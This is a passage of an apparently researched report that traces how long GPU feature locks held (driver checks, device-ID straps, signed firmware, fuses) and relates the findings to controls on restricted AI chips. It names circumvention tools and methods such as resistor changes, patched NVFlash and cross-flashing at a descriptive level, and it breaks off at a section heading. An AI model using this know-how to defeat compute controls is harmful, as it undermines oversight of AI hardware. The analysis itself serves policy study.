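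The lock held for 28 to 31 months on the RTX 2080, which went on sale in September 2018, and for nearly five years on the GTX 1080, which went on sale in May 2016. Both estimates may be a little high, because NVIDIA didn't necessarily offer vGPU on the matching Tesla cards from the first day.

At first the tool worked only on Linux with KVM. Others maintained it as NVIDIA updated its software. *NVIDIA vGPU with the 510 driver* credits a member of the project's chat group with porting the unlock to that version, and reports testing it on a Turing-generation card.

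The method seems to have stopped working with the next generation, Ampere. From Ampere on, NVIDIA's professional cards provide vGPU through SR-IOV, a standard that lets one card appear to the computer as several devices. According to NVIDIA's note on passthrough, GeForce doesn't support SR-IOV. Tom's Hardware listed an Ampere chip among those the tool could unlock, but a later copy of *vgpu_unlock* names Maxwell, Pascal and Turing cards, plus Volta as untested. The driver can be made to accept a newer GeForce card, but the card still doesn't present the extra devices that vGPU needs. Of the five locks here, this is the only one where a newer generation appears to have defeated the old method by moving part of the function out of the driver.

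### Direct memory access between GPUs

Running a large AI model on several GPUs requires constantly moving data between them. Peer-to-peer access lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly, instead of passing the data through the computer's main memory.

NVIDIA withdrew this feature from GeForce in stages. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia confirms GeForce cards lack P2P support* says that the 10 series had it over PCIe, the ordinary connection between a card and the computer, and the 20 series had it only over NVLink, a bridge that joins two cards. RTX 3090s still had it over NVLink, although the article says that the 30 series lacked it completely. In *Low performance when running over NVLink*, sheepymeh (2024) reports that two RTX 3090s using NVIDIA's ordinary driver exchanged about 102 gigabytes per second over NVLink.

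The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022 without NVLink. Its driver at first reported that peer-to-peer access was available, but transfers failed or corrupted the data. After owners complained, NVIDIA replied that the card didn't support peer-to-peer access and that future drivers would report it as unavailable. Driver 525.105.17 made that change in early 2023, and Puget Systems, a workstation builder, wrote that NVIDIA intended the feature to be unavailable on GeForce. The change helped some owners because their programs stopped crashing and used the slower route. But in the thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, one poster found that three cards performed barely better than two.

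According to Tom's Hardware, the $6,800 RTX 6000 Ada had peer-to-peer access and used the same chip as the $1,599 RTX 4090, which suggests the lock was purely a product decision. The people who broke it gave a more complicated explanation, quoted in replies to Ivan04012025 (2025), *RTX4090 and RTX4060Ti no P2P*. They said NVIDIA's usual method relies on "mailbox" hardware that was either missing from the 4090 or disabled, and that early drivers had tried to send data through it anyway. The H100, a data-centre chip, had a newer method that makes a card's memory directly addressable over PCIe. The patch makes the driver use the H100's routines on a 4090, with some corrections.

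So NVIDIA's claim that the card didn't support peer-to-peer access was reasonable, at least for the usual method. The restriction still counts as a feature lock, because the chip could provide that access another way and NVIDIA already had most of the code.

The patch came from tinygrad, an AI software project run by George Hotz, whose company sells a multi-GPU computer called the tinybox. It was public by 14 April 2024, about 18 months after the 4090 went on sale. That day a user called sheepymeh reported that it also worked on RTX 3090s, where it raised the speed between the best-connected pairs of cards from about 16 to 50 gigabytes per second. The 3090 had been on sale since September 2020, so its lock on access over PCIe had held for about three and a half years.

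The patch did not help every user. It forced all traffic over PCIe, so the transfer speed between sheepymeh's two NVLink-connected GPUs fell from 102 gigabytes per second to 17. Hotz replied that his company maintained the driver only for the tinybox and that someone else would have to fix the problem. Another user, Ivan04012025, couldn't get a 4090 and a 4060 Ti to share memory.

NVIDIA has neither relaxed this lock nor stopped the patch. A reply in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, says that the 50 series doesn't support P2P, but *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* describes two of these cards using it with a patched version of NVIDIA's open driver code. *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (2026) reports the same for RTX 3090s with driver 590.48.01. An NVIDIA software library still reported P2P as missing on the RTX 3090s, and vLLM, a program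 for running language models, used that result, so the owner also had to change one line of vLLM.

The benefit of peer-to-peer access may be small. The owner of the 3090s claimed 10 to 30 percent more speed, but he had tuned other software at the same time. The test on the 5090s changed only whether the cards used peer-to-peer access, and it showed an average gain of 2.7 percent in a single run. Training a model might benefit more than running one, because it usually involves more traffic between cards.

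This patch also shows the limits of moving driver work onto the card. According to NVIDIA's notes, its published source code works only on cards with the GPU System Processor, so these cards already ran much of their management code as firmware. But the code that controlled peer-to-peer access still ran on the host, where anyone could edit it.

### Why some of these locks lasted for years

| Lock | Start | First public break | Held for | Who broke it | What NVIDIA did |
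|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadro features on GeForce | October 1999 | Probably 2001 | 15 to 26 months | Hobbyist | Released drivers that the patch had to catch up with |
| Encoding sessions | 2012 at the earliest | By July 2018 | At most about 6 years | Hobbyists | Raised the cap |
| Virtual-machine block | Late May 2014 | 1 June 2014 | About a week | Company engineer | Tightened it, then dropped it in 2021 |
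| vGPU (RTX 2080) | September 2018 | Early 2021 | 28 to 31 months | Hobbyist | Used SR-IOV from the next generation |
| Peer-to-peer access (RTX 4090) | October 2022 | April 2024 | 18 months | Company | Kept the lock, but the patch still works |

All five locks were in software that the owner could change, but one lasted a week and others lasted years. Differences in demand explain much of this. The virtual-machine block took away a feature people were using, and a Linux virtualization engineer got around it almost immediately. Few people at home need vGPU, which lets several virtual machines share a GPU, and Tom's Hardware questioned whether a typical consumer had any use for it even after the unlock.

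Missing documentation probably also slowed the vGPU break. Open-IOV says the lack of documentation held back GPU virtualization in general, though it writes such documentation and has a reason to stress its importance. Missing documentation is a weaker explanation for the 4090, because NVIDIA had published the relevant source code months before the card went on sale.

Demand doesn't fully explain how long the 4090's lock held either. Owners complained within weeks, but the patch took a year and a half. Many of them could put up with the slower route or buy professional cards, as one poster on NVIDIA's forum advised. The patch also took more skill than removing a refusal, since it depended on realising that a method built for another chip would work on this one. Hotz's company had both the skill and a product that would benefit.

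These holding times therefore mostly reflect how long it took before someone with the right skills cared enough to try, and are little guide to how strong the driver was as a barrier. A company that has bought thousands of restricted AI chips would care from the day the chips arrived, so the week that the virtual-machine block lasted is a better guide to how long a control in an ordinary driver would hold than the years that the vGPU lock lasted.

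## Locks that depend on device-ID straps

SoftQuadro changed the driver. Some owners instead changed the device ID that the card reports to the driver, first by soldering and later with software. NVIDIA made this harder several times, and the method seems to have stopped working on cards from 2014 onwards, although the evidence for that is thin.

### How a card gets its identity

The same GPU design is used on boards with different kinds and amounts of memory, so the chip has to read its board's configuration at start-up. envytools' *PSTRAPS*, part of an independent project that documents NVIDIA hardware, explains how. For the first few cycles after a reset, nothing drives the chip's memory pins, so a small resistor on the board pulls each pin high or low. The chip reads these levels as bits, called straps, some of which supply the last few bits of the device ID.

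The resistors set only the default strap values. Starting with the TNT chip of the late 1990s, software could override those values while the computer was running. From 2002, chips could also load replacement values from the memory that holds the video BIOS, along with a mask specifying which bits to replace. An owner could therefore try to change a card's identity by altering the resistors, editing the stored values or running a program on the host.

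The number of strap bits limits which products a card can imitate, because *n* bits allow only 2ⁿ IDs. envytools' *GPU chips* lists four possible IDs for the chip in the first GeForce, 32 for the chip in the GTX 480, and 64 for the chip in the GTX 680 and GTX 690. Straps cannot change the rest of the ID, so a card can imitate only products built on the same chip.

Changing a card's device ID unlocks only the features that the driver was blocking because of the old ID. It doesn't add memory, raise the clock speed, or restore circuits that NVIDIA has disabled.

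### From soldering to software

Owners of the first GeForce cards were soldering them to show a Quadro ID before SoftQuadro existed, so the strap on those cards held no longer than the driver check, which lasted 15 to 26 months. Reputator, a collector of old graphics cards, later confirmed the method by making the opposite change, because he had Quadros and wanted GeForces for his benchmarks. He moved two resistors on a first-generation Quadro and one on a Quadro2 Pro, and NVIDIA's driver then treated both as GeForce cards. At GeForce clock speeds, both ran the game Quake 3 about 15 percent faster when identified as GeForces.

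Nikolajchuk's RivaTuner made the soldering unnecessary. Neowin's *RivaTuner 2.0 Release Candidate 11* describes an added small driver, NVStrap, that loaded early in the Windows start-up and overrode the ID, so neither Windows nor NVIDIA's driver detected the real one. Release Candidate 11 is undated, but it supports the GeForce4, so it dates from February 2002 or later.

By then NVIDIA had already responded. Changing the ID was no longer enough to unlock the Quadro features on the GeForce4 because, according to RivaTuner's notes, the newest chips had "hardwired protection" against the change. Only the SoftQuadro4 scripts, which patched the driver, could get around it. Reputator had run into something similar when he changed a Quadro's ID in RivaTuner. The driver identified the card as a GeForce but kept offering Quadro options, so he concluded that it was checking a register on the card that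 software couldn't reach. Another collector replied that the override worked on drivers before the 27 series but needed an extra patch after that. Reputator hadn't tried the patch.

These accounts fit together if the driver had begun to compare the reported ID with other evidence of the card's real identity. Such a check is a second lock, but it sits in the driver, where an owner could remove it. The unlock then needed the same upkeep as SoftQuadro. TechPowerUp (2004) lists seven new NVIDIA drivers for which a single RivaTuner release had to update its "antiprotection" scripts. NVIDIA changed the hardware protection again for the GeForce 6 series, but Neowin's *RivaTuner 2.0 RC 15.5 released* reports that a later NVStrap unlocked Quadro features on some of those cards.

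### Reopened pipelines on the GeForce 6800

NVStrap could override more than the device ID. The GeForce 6800 launched on 14 April 2004 with 12 active pixel pipelines (the circuits that compute the colour of each point on the screen) and 5 vertex processors, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce 6800*. The full chip had 16 pipelines and 6 vertex processors. TweakPC's *RivaTuner 2.0 Release Candidate 15.1* describes a new panel for switching the missing units back on. The next RivaTuner release came out on 4 October 2004, so the panel existed by then and the lock had held for less than six months.

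RivaTuner broke the lock on only a small share of cards. According to its notes, NVIDIA had masked the units in software on some cards and in hardware on others, and the program could reopen only the software-masked ones. TweakPC soon reported that fewer than one card in ten unlocked successfully. 2Xtreme21 pointed out in *How to unlock Pipelines and Vertex Shader on a 6800 (nu/le/gs)* that some units were off because they were faulty, and that the change existed only on the host computer, so it was lost if the owner uninstalled RivaTuner or moved the card to another machine. Release Candidate 15.3, announced in the forum post *new rivatuner*, then added a script that removed the mask from the card's BIOS, which made the change permanent.

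Owners of a related card that Dell sold, the 6800 GTO, had less success unlocking it. Someone replying in *6800GTO Help* wrote that most new ones stopped unlocking towards the end of October, and guessed that Dell or NVIDIA had begun physically disabling the units once word of RivaTuner spread. The original poster's card listed its missing units as masked in hardware, which fits that guess, but an ordinary batch of chips with more faults would also explain the masking.

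### A GTX 480 that reported itself as a Tesla

In March 2011 a developer on NVIDIA's forum changed the stored setting on a GTX 480 so that the card identified as a Tesla C2050, a professional computing card with the same chip. He described the result in *GTX480 to C2050 hack or unlocking TCC-mode on GeForce*. The chip had launched on 26 March 2010, so the lock had held for just under a year.

He did this because his program drew graphics on one GTX 480 and simulated physics on another, and the physics card's data transfers slowed sharply under heavy load. Tesla cards could use a driver mode called TCC, which bypasses the Windows graphics system, but NVIDIA didn't offer it on GeForce. The card could run in TCC mode under its new name. Ordinary transfers from the computer to the card rose from about 3.4 to 5.1 gigabytes per second, and the slowdowns stopped.

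A diagnostic program also now listed two copy engines, the circuits that move data on and off the card, instead of one. envytools lists two for this chip, so the second was probably there all along and the driver had been ignoring it on GeForce. Double-precision arithmetic still ran at the same speed, to within a tenth of a percent, and the card still had no error-correcting memory.

One user replied that Linux users already got the faster transfers on an unmodified GTX 480 because the bottleneck was Windows, which made the gain look smaller. Another user set the wrong values on a GTX 470, and his computer no longer detected the card. An owner who hoped to turn a GTX 580 into a Quadro 6000 also failed at first. Changing the strap bits alone could not have worked, because the two products' IDs differ in digits that the straps don't control.

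### Did NVIDIA close the stored-setting route?

In *Hacking NVidia Cards into their Professional Counterparts*, gnif says NVIDIA quickly disabled this method by changing its drivers to read only the physical straps. This is the usual account, but gnif gave no date or driver version, and later reports fit it poorly.

In November 2013, well after gnif wrote, *GeForce 4xx/Fermi to Quadro Modifying Quide* (2013) announced instructions for turning three GeForce models from the Fermi generation, which includes the GTX 480, into Quadros. In May 2014, in a reply to Allso (2014), a user called vacaloca reported following those instructions successfully on a GT 440, without soldering. If NVIDIA did change its drivers, the change didn't prevent the modification on every Fermi card.

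gnif also wrote that straps had been useless for several generations before the GTX 480. SonicAndSmoke (2016), in *Hacking NVidia Cards into their Professional Counterparts*, claimed to have converted GeForce 8, 9 and 200 cards through the stored setting, which would cover exactly those generations. He didn't say when he had done it, so the route may have been open for years before anyone described it.

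The evidence conflicts on whether the next generation, Kepler, kept the stored override. envytools lists most of the registers that hold it only up to the last chips before Kepler, which suggests that NVIDIA removed them. A poster in *Hacking NVidia Cards into their Professional Counterparts* wrote that Kepler's stored straps looked much like Fermi's. SonicAndSmoke searched his Kepler card's BIOS at the old location and found only generic-looking values. However, gnif showed that the resistors still worked on Kepler.

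### Two resistors on a GTX 690

gnif had bought a GTX 690, a card with two Kepler GPUs, for games and for a desk with several monitors. It drove three screens under Windows, as NVIDIA had advertised. Under Linux, NVIDIA's driver reserved the feature for Quadro cards, and the Quadro K5000, which used the same GPU, cost far more. Hackaday (2013) put the difference at nearly $800 and gnif at over $1,000. The K5000 also had only one GPU, with a clock about a quarter slower.

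A device ID has four hexadecimal digits (0 to 9, then A to F). The GTX 690's was 1188 and the K5000's was 11BA, so only the last two digits had to change. gnif had no circuit diagram, but by inspecting and measuring the board he found two resistors that each set one of those digits. On older cards, a strap was either high or low and carried one bit, but NVIDIA had changed the scheme so that the chip measured how strongly the resistor pulled, which let a single resistor encode a whole digit. gnif replaced both resistors, and one of the card's two GPUs then appeared as a K5000. He got his multi-monitor desktop with the Linux driver.

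By 15 March 2013, gnif had published the finding, about ten months after the GTX 690 went on sale in May 2012. The lock may have resisted people for less time than that, because the K5000, the card being imitated, reached buyers only later in 2012. gnif said that he had first posted on NVIDIA's forum, which deleted the post without comment. NVIDIA hadn't responded when Broekhuijsen covered the story in *Tweaker Turns GeForce GTX 690 Into a Quadro K5000*, which cautioned that a card with a K5000's name might not perform like one.

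Independent confirmation came within days. On 25 March a user called verybigbadboy reported in gnif's thread that he had found the resistors on a different card, the GTX 680, just over a year after its launch. He wanted to hand the card to a virtual machine, and he tried it under several names. As a Tesla K10 or a GRID K2, a card for virtual desktops, it worked however often he restarted the virtual machine, but as a K5000 it worked only until the first restart. These results are the best illustration of what an ID can do, because the chip was the same each time and only the name had changed. In April Saibot (2013), in *Hacking NVidia Cards into their Professional Counterparts*, followed verybigbadboy's instructions and reported a GTX 680 running perfectly as a GRID K2 in VMware's desktop software.

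This break was harder to copy than a driver patch because it required soldering and because card makers lay out their boards differently, so somebody had to find the resistors again for each design. One Asus GTX 680 crashed with the resistor values that had worked for verybigbadboy and needed different ones. Owners of some GT 640 cards never found the resistors. The measured-resistor scheme could also be unreliable, and one modified GTX 780 Ti reported one ID when cold and another when hot. gnif didn't want to risk his only GTX 690 searching for the second GPU's resistors, and readers donated more than $1,000 towards another card. A company with thousands of identical boards would have to find the resistors only once.

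### What the new name didn't unlock

Four years later, gnif (2017) clarified that the change had let him use a multi-monitor feature that NVIDIA had blocked in software under Linux, and had made cards behave better in virtual machines, but had not enabled any extra compute functions. He was describing Kepler cards. Making a GTX 480 identify as a Tesla had enabled TCC mode and a second copy engine, both of which matter for computing.

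Other owners had problems with specific uses of their converted cards. One turned a GTX 680 into a K5000 to get finer colour in Photoshop, but the converted card didn't display it, although his genuine low-end Quadro could. Another converted a card to a GRID K2 in 2017 and couldn't get NVIDIA's driver to work with it in a Windows 10 virtual machine, though something other than the conversion may have been at fault.

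Changing the model a card reported did not change its core count either. When verybigbadboy's GTX 680 reported itself as a GTX 670, a lower model with fewer cores, it kept all 1,536 cores. Broekhuijsen likewise expected a GTX 670's disabled cores to stay off whatever model the card reported.

### Maxwell and after

NVIDIA's next generation, Maxwell, went on sale in February 2014 with the GTX 750 Ti. The old method looked promising because the IDs of the card and its professional counterpart, the Quadro K2200, ended in the same digits as those of the GTX 680 and K5000, respectively. In October 2016, Gustavxerxes, a user in the same discussion as SonicAndSmoke, removed the BIOS memory chip from his 750 Ti to trace the wiring and changed the resistors he thought were the straps. The last two digits of the ID did not change, and Linux had trouble starting with some resistor values.

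He may have changed the wrong resistors, since his board didn't follow NVIDIA's standard layout. But he also compared pictures of the standard 750 Ti and K2200 and saw resistors in the same positions on both. Under Kepler's scheme, one resistor should have been in a different position. This is reasonable evidence that NVIDIA had changed the design again, though it doesn't show what the new design was. Owners of the GTX 970, GTX 980 and Titan X asked for a method the same year, and some offered their cards for experiments, but nobody replied with one that worked.

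gnif's explanation was fuses. In April 2017 he wrote that NVIDIA had more likely blown "E-Fuses or similar" on the chip during manufacture. He offered no measurement, and he was explaining why professional features stayed off, not where Maxwell keeps its ID. NVIDIA's chips certainly contain fuses, because Kościelnicka (2013), in *PCI/PCIE/AGP bus interface and card management logic*, lists a block of them. NVIDIA could also make a chip whose identity no strap can alter, since envytools gives the GF117 of 2012 only one possible ID. Neither fact shows that Maxwell stores its identity in fuses.

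| Card | Launch | First public change of setting | Held for | What it opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GeForce | October 1999 | Before SoftQuadro, so probably by 2001 | At most 15 to 26 months | Quadro features |
| GeForce 6800 | April 2004 | By early October 2004 | Under 6 months | Extra pipelines on fewer than one card in ten |
| GTX 480 | March 2010 | March 2011 | About 12 months | TCC mode and a second copy engine |
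| GTX 680 | March 2012 | March 2013 | About 12 months | Reliable use in a virtual machine |
| GTX 690 | May 2012 | March 2013 | About 10 months | Multi-monitor support under Linux |
| GTX 750 Ti | February 2014 | None reported by October 2016 | At least 32 months | Nothing |

The 32 months for the GTX 750 Ti are weak evidence that the lock was strong. They rest on one documented attempt, and the main reason to solder had faded by then because Williamson's patch, available from June 2014, gave owners an easier way to use a GeForce card in a virtual machine. NVIDIA may well have made the strap impossible to change, but the driver still accepted a false ID from software on the host, as vgpu_unlock later showed on Maxwell cards.

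## Locks enforced in firmware

A graphics card keeps its video BIOS in a small memory chip on the board, and the GPU reads it each time it starts. If the GPU runs whatever firmware is stored there, an owner can remove a firmware lock by loading a different file. Owners of AMD's Radeon cards did this for years. NVIDIA made it much harder by having its chips check the firmware's signature, but owners could still load firmware that NVIDIA had signed for a different card.

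### Reopened shaders on Radeon cards

AMD built the Radeon HD 6950 and the more expensive HD 6970 from the same chip, but turned off some of the 6950's shaders, the small processors that do most of a GPU's arithmetic. According to *AMD Radeon HD 6950 to HD 6970 Mod* (W1zzard, 2010), AMD could disable shaders either by setting fuses, which nobody knew how to reverse, or by having the video BIOS turn them off at start-up. AMD mostly used the BIOS method for engineering samples and review cards, but it had apparently used it on every HD 6950 then shipping. An HD 6950 with an HD 6970 BIOS ran all 1,536 shaders.

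W1zzard published the method for unlocking the Radeon HD 6950 on 26 December 2010. *HIS AMD Radeon HD 6950 2GB Review* (Mannick, 2010) is dated 14 December, around the launch, so the lock held for about 12 days. By late March, readers had reported results for 696 cards. Of these, 672 (97 percent) unlocked and worked properly, 23 unlocked but drew pictures with errors, and one didn't unlock. Readers chose whether to report, so the true share of cards that unlocked properly could be somewhat different. One owner commented under TechPowerUp's *AMD Radeon HD 6950 Can be Unlocked to HD 6970* (2010) that he would have to return his card because the unlock had failed.

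The new BIOS also applied the HD 6970's clock speeds and voltages, which not every HD 6950 could handle. One Gigabyte card kept crashing until its owner restored an HD 6950 BIOS and changed only the shader setting. The power limit didn't change, so a converted card slowed down under heavy load sooner than a real HD 6970. Raising the limit by 20 percent in AMD's control software fixed that, but the card then drew 252 watts against a specification of 225.

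The card maker MSI wrote a BIOS to unlock its own version of the HD 6950, according to Vortez's *MSI R6950 Twin Frozr III Power Edition Unlocking*. MSI presumably wanted its card to look like a bargain and had little reason to protect AMD's price difference. Many owners reported that MSI's BIOS didn't work for them, and Vortez suspected that newer chips had their extra shaders cut off with a laser.

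AMD left the same opening in the Radeon R9 290, which went on sale in early November 2013 with 2,560 of its chip's 2,816 shaders active. According to Mujtaba's *New Radeon R9 290 Cards Can Not be Unlocked To R9 290X*, the owner of a PowerColor card was the first person known to unlock one. The lock held for less than three weeks. By 22 November a British shop was selling pre-unlocked cards with a two-year warranty, which Wccftech listed at £360, £30 more than the ordinary version.

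This time most cards didn't unlock. A reader commenting on PC Perspective's *So Apparently Some R9 290 Cards Can Flash in to a 290X* (2013) estimated that flashing worked on about 20 percent of XFX cards, 70 to 90 percent of PowerColor, Club3D and VTX3D cards, and no cards from other brands. Another reader had heard of an Asus card that unlocked. Softpedia's *VTX3D Radeon R9 290 Unlocked to R9 290X* gives the likely reason. The company behind PowerColor and VTX3D hadn't received enough of the cut-down chips in time, so it used full ones and relied on the BIOS to limit them.

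Mujtaba reports that only chips made before the 38th week of the year could be unlocked. That week fell in September, before the card went on sale, so if the report is right, AMD had switched to permanently locked chips before anyone broke the BIOS lock. The supply of unlockable cards then ran out as shops sold the older stock.

The Radeon RX 460 went on sale in August 2016, and its lock held for about four months. In December the overclocker der8auer released modified BIOS files for two models, which raised the number of active shaders from 896 to 1,024 and performance by about 8 percent. *AMD RX 460 BIOS unlocked for 1024 Stream Processors* (Tyson, 2016) reported that he had tested six cards, all successfully. But AMD's newest driver accepted only cards with a verified BIOS signature, so owners of unlocked cards had to stay on the previous driver. The driver ran this check on the host computer,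 so it had the same weakness as any other driver lock.

### How NVIDIA checks a signature

NVIDIA began signing firmware with the Maxwell generation, mainly to stop fraud, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools*. Around 2010, sellers were loading false firmware onto cheap cards to pass them off as better ones. HotHardware credits the signatures with ending most of this fraud, but also blames them for poor support of newer cards in Nouveau, the independent Linux driver. NVIDIA had anticipated this problem and, in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, offered to work out a way to supply Nouveau with signed firmware.

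An owner normally replaces a video BIOS with NVFlash, NVIDIA's own utility. The new file has to pass these checks:

1. NVFlash, running on the host computer, compares the identification numbers in the file with those of the card and checks that the file is intact.
2. A Falcon control processor on the card verifies the signature, and then either writes the file to the memory chip or refuses.
3. At the next start, code built permanently into the GPU reads the new BIOS before the driver loads, as Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* explains, and the chain of signature checks begins.
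4. NVIDIA's driver can still refuse to run a card whose BIOS it considers unsigned.

An owner can avoid the first two checks by writing directly to the memory chip with an external device. The start-up check matters more because the owner can't replace the code that begins it.

NVIDIA has since simplified how the firmware loads. On Ampere cards, the driver must extract code from the video BIOS and manage two control processors while the firmware loads in stages. Starting with the Hopper data-centre chips, a separate security processor boots from its own permanent memory and verifies a loader, which then verifies the main management firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation. This should leave fewer places for a mistake.

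An attacker needs either NVIDIA's secret key or a flaw to get modified firmware past these signature checks. A flaw in the chip's permanent code would be the most valuable, because NVIDIA couldn't fix it in chips it had already sold. NVIDIA can fix a flaw in signed firmware by releasing a new version, but the old version's signature remains valid, so the chip also has to reject old versions.

The remaining weakness is that a genuine signature doesn't prove NVIDIA approved the firmware for that particular card. Exploiting this requires neither the key nor a flaw in the signature check. Driver 470.05, which lifted the mining limiter, was a similar case.

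### When BIOS editing stopped working

Signatures ended BIOS editing later than the GeForce 900 series in 2014, the point press reports usually give. In *Extract and Flash GTX 970 and 980 Firmware*, a thread with about a million views, Zoson distributed edited BIOS files for two cards in that series and credited another user's patched version of NVFlash. A second thread, *Working NVFlash that can flash modified GTX970/980 BIOS's*, reports the same thing, and one user replied that the edited power limit took effect.

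If a patch to NVFlash was enough, the check that stopped people on these cards ran on the host computer. The lock held for at most 21 months, from September 2014 to June 2016, which is the date of the latest version in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA NVFlash with Certificate Checks Bypassed* (2016). It probably held for much less time, because that page also offers an earlier version.

*Patched NVFlash Allows RTX 20-series FE Cards to be Flashed with Custom* dates the end of BIOS editing to the next generation, Pascal, which went on sale in May 2016. That date fits the evidence better. NVIDIA had been signing firmware since Maxwell, but Pascal seems to have been the first generation with a check on the card that owners couldn't patch.

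### Swapping one signed BIOS for another

Owners could still load a BIOS that NVIDIA had signed for a different card with the same chip, a practice called cross-flashing. They mostly wanted a higher power limit, which is another feature lock. A GPU slows down when it reaches its limit, and makers allow more power on their expensive models.

NVFlash used to let owners override a warning that a BIOS was for a different board. NVIDIA removed that option for the RTX 20 series, which went on sale in September 2018. A modder called Vipeax released a patched NVFlash that skipped the board check. btarunr's announcement of the patch is undated, but the first replies discuss BIOS versions from October 2018, so the restriction probably lasted only a few weeks. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA NVFlash with Board Id Mismatch Disabled* (2020) lists more than 133,000 downloads.

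In August 2023 two new tools extended this to later cards. *nvflashk* (2023) describes how its developer, who called himself Kefi, had wanted to load a 1,000-watt BIOS onto his RTX 4090, but NVFlash had blocked it because the board numbers didn't match. He found a bypass for this check that NVIDIA had left in NVFlash, and forced it to stay on. With his tool, owners of later RTX 4090s, which NVIDIA had limited to 1.07 volts, could go back to 1.1 volts. One user replaced the 350-watt BIOS on an MSI RTX 3080 with a 450-watt one made for an Asus card.

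The other tool, OMGVflash, came from a user then posting as Veii (Deleted member 218758, 2023, *(omg)vflash*). It skipped more of NVFlash's checks, including the one that prevents downgrades. Veii had worked on it for many months and appears to have shared an early version privately in June 2022. He disagreed with Kefi's description of the bypass as a backdoor. He wrote that NVIDIA's engineers had left it there for debugging, and that NVFlash allows more on cards whose BIOS carries an engineering certificate.

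Neither tool could give a recent card a new product identity. Veii wrote that the Falcon controlled whether a card could take a new identity, and that it blocked the change on the RTX 30 and 40 series. Owners could use the tools to get another card's power and voltage limits, but not to turn a GeForce into a professional card or unlock a function such as vGPU.

### Was the signature lock broken?

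TechPowerUp, the news site that hosted both tools, reported the bypass on 21 August 2023 in *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled by Groundbreaking*. According to the article, owners could now modify the BIOS however they wanted on cards up to the RTX 20 series, and could cross-flash newer ones. Other coverage did not make this distinction. For example, Peddie wrote in *Flasher plays dangerously with Nvidia cards* that the signature bypass extended even to the RTX 4090.

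The tools' developers claimed less than that. Kefi didn't believe his tool could load modified BIOSes, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* mentioned despite its title. Veii's first post suggested that people could load any file with correct checksums, but he soon added that the tool couldn't load files "that the average joe made". He later wrote that a Pascal card would accept changes to the signed part of its BIOS, but that the driver would then not run the card, and that NVIDIA had blocked even those changes on newer cards.

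Users in *(omg)vflash* soon tested the claims. One changed two letters in the start-up message of his GTX 1070 Ti, a Pascal card. The Falcon returned a signature error and blocked the write. When he reloaded the original BIOS first, he got a different error, and the modified one still wouldn't load. Another user changed two bytes in an unsigned part of a GTX 1050 Ti's BIOS, and NVIDIA's ordinary NVFlash accepted the file. The change unlocked nothing and didn't require either of the new tools, so it shows only that the signature on that card doesn't cover the whole BIOS.

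An RTX 3080 owner swapped one module in his BIOS for a newer version, and NVflashk rejected the file as invalid. This is weak evidence that the card's signature check blocks modified files, because the rejection may have come from NVFlash's own check that the file is intact, before the card checked the signature. Veii said that RTX 30 and 40 cards have a further check that depends on a secret key, but he offered no test of it.

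TechPowerUp's headline was therefore wrong for the RTX 30 and 40 series, and the tests give little support for it on older cards. The tools had broken the host computer's comparison of identification numbers, which was useful, but Vipeax had already done this for the RTX 20 series about five years earlier.

Some laptops may be an exception. Someone replying to Deleted member 218758 recalled that around 2019 or 2020 a modder called Prema got a customised BIOS running on a mobile Quadro P5200, a Pascal chip that normally ran at low clock speeds. A commenter at TechPowerUp wrote that mobile cards seemed to accept modified firmware if the owner wrote it directly to the memory chip. Both were writing from memory, and neither reported a test. If they were right, NVIDIA's start-up check was incomplete on some Pascal laptops, and it would be too strong to claim that nobody has run modified firmware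 since 2016.

Researchers have also studied the Falcon in the NVIDIA chip used by Nintendo's Switch console. Switchbrew's *TSEC* documents the Falcon's three security modes and the registers that control them. Veii called the work on that family of chips valuable and thought it could help with some older graphics cards, but he saw no future in it for newer ones. Neither of the 2023 tools changes the Falcon's code, and none of the feature locks described here was broken because of the Switch research.

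### Two holding times for one kind of firmware

The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, so its restriction on cross-flashing between mismatched boards held for about ten months. Some owners had already swapped BIOSes between boards that NVFlash treated as compatible. Veii expected NVIDIA to fix the bypass permanently in later RTX 40 cards, but a newer patched NVFlash is advertised as offering the same bypass for the RTX 50 series, which went on sale in January 2025.

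The RTX 3080 is a better starting point than a Pascal card for measuring how long the lock against modified firmware has held, because the doubtful laptop reports don't affect it. The card went on sale in September 2020, and the failed attempt described above came 35 months later. No public tool appears to have got further by October 2026, so the lock would have held for at least six years.

| Lock | Start | First public break | Held for |
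|---|---|---|---|
| HD 6950 shaders | December 2010 | 26 December 2010 | About 12 days |
| R9 290 shaders | November 2013 | By 22 November 2013 | Under 3 weeks, on some cards |
| RX 460 shaders | August 2016 | December 2016 | About 4 months |
| GTX 970 and 980, modified BIOS | September 2014 | By June 2016 | At most 21 months |
| RTX 20 series, BIOS for another board | September 2018 | Probably October 2018 | A few weeks |
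| RTX 4090, BIOS for another board | October 2022 | August 2023 | About 10 months |
| RTX 3080, modified BIOS | September 2020 | None known | At least 35 months, probably 6 years |

The lock went six years without a public break, which is a long time given how many people owned cards with it, but most of them didn't need to defeat the signature. Overclockers wanted more power, and they could often get enough by installing a signed BIOS from a card with a higher power limit. Others changed the hardware. A reader of Tom's Hardware described altering the resistor that a card uses to measure its power consumption, so that the card draws far more than its limit while measuring a normal amount. The signed firmware on such a card is intact and still enforces the limit, but it uses a false measurement.

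NVIDIA could have prevented most cross-flashing by having the chip, instead of NVFlash, check that a BIOS belonged to the board. An AI chip would similarly need to check that a signed licence was issued for that individual chip. Otherwise, an owner could copy one valid licence to thousands of other chips.

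## Limits fused into the silicon

NVIDIA's signed firmware must identify the product it is running on, and on recent chips much of that information comes from fuses. In 2026 outsiders used software to override the fuse settings on one NVIDIA data-centre chip, even though fuses ought to be the strongest enforcement layer because nobody can reset them. One of the outsiders then reported blowing extra fuses to remove more of the chip's restrictions.

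### Stored bits and severed connections

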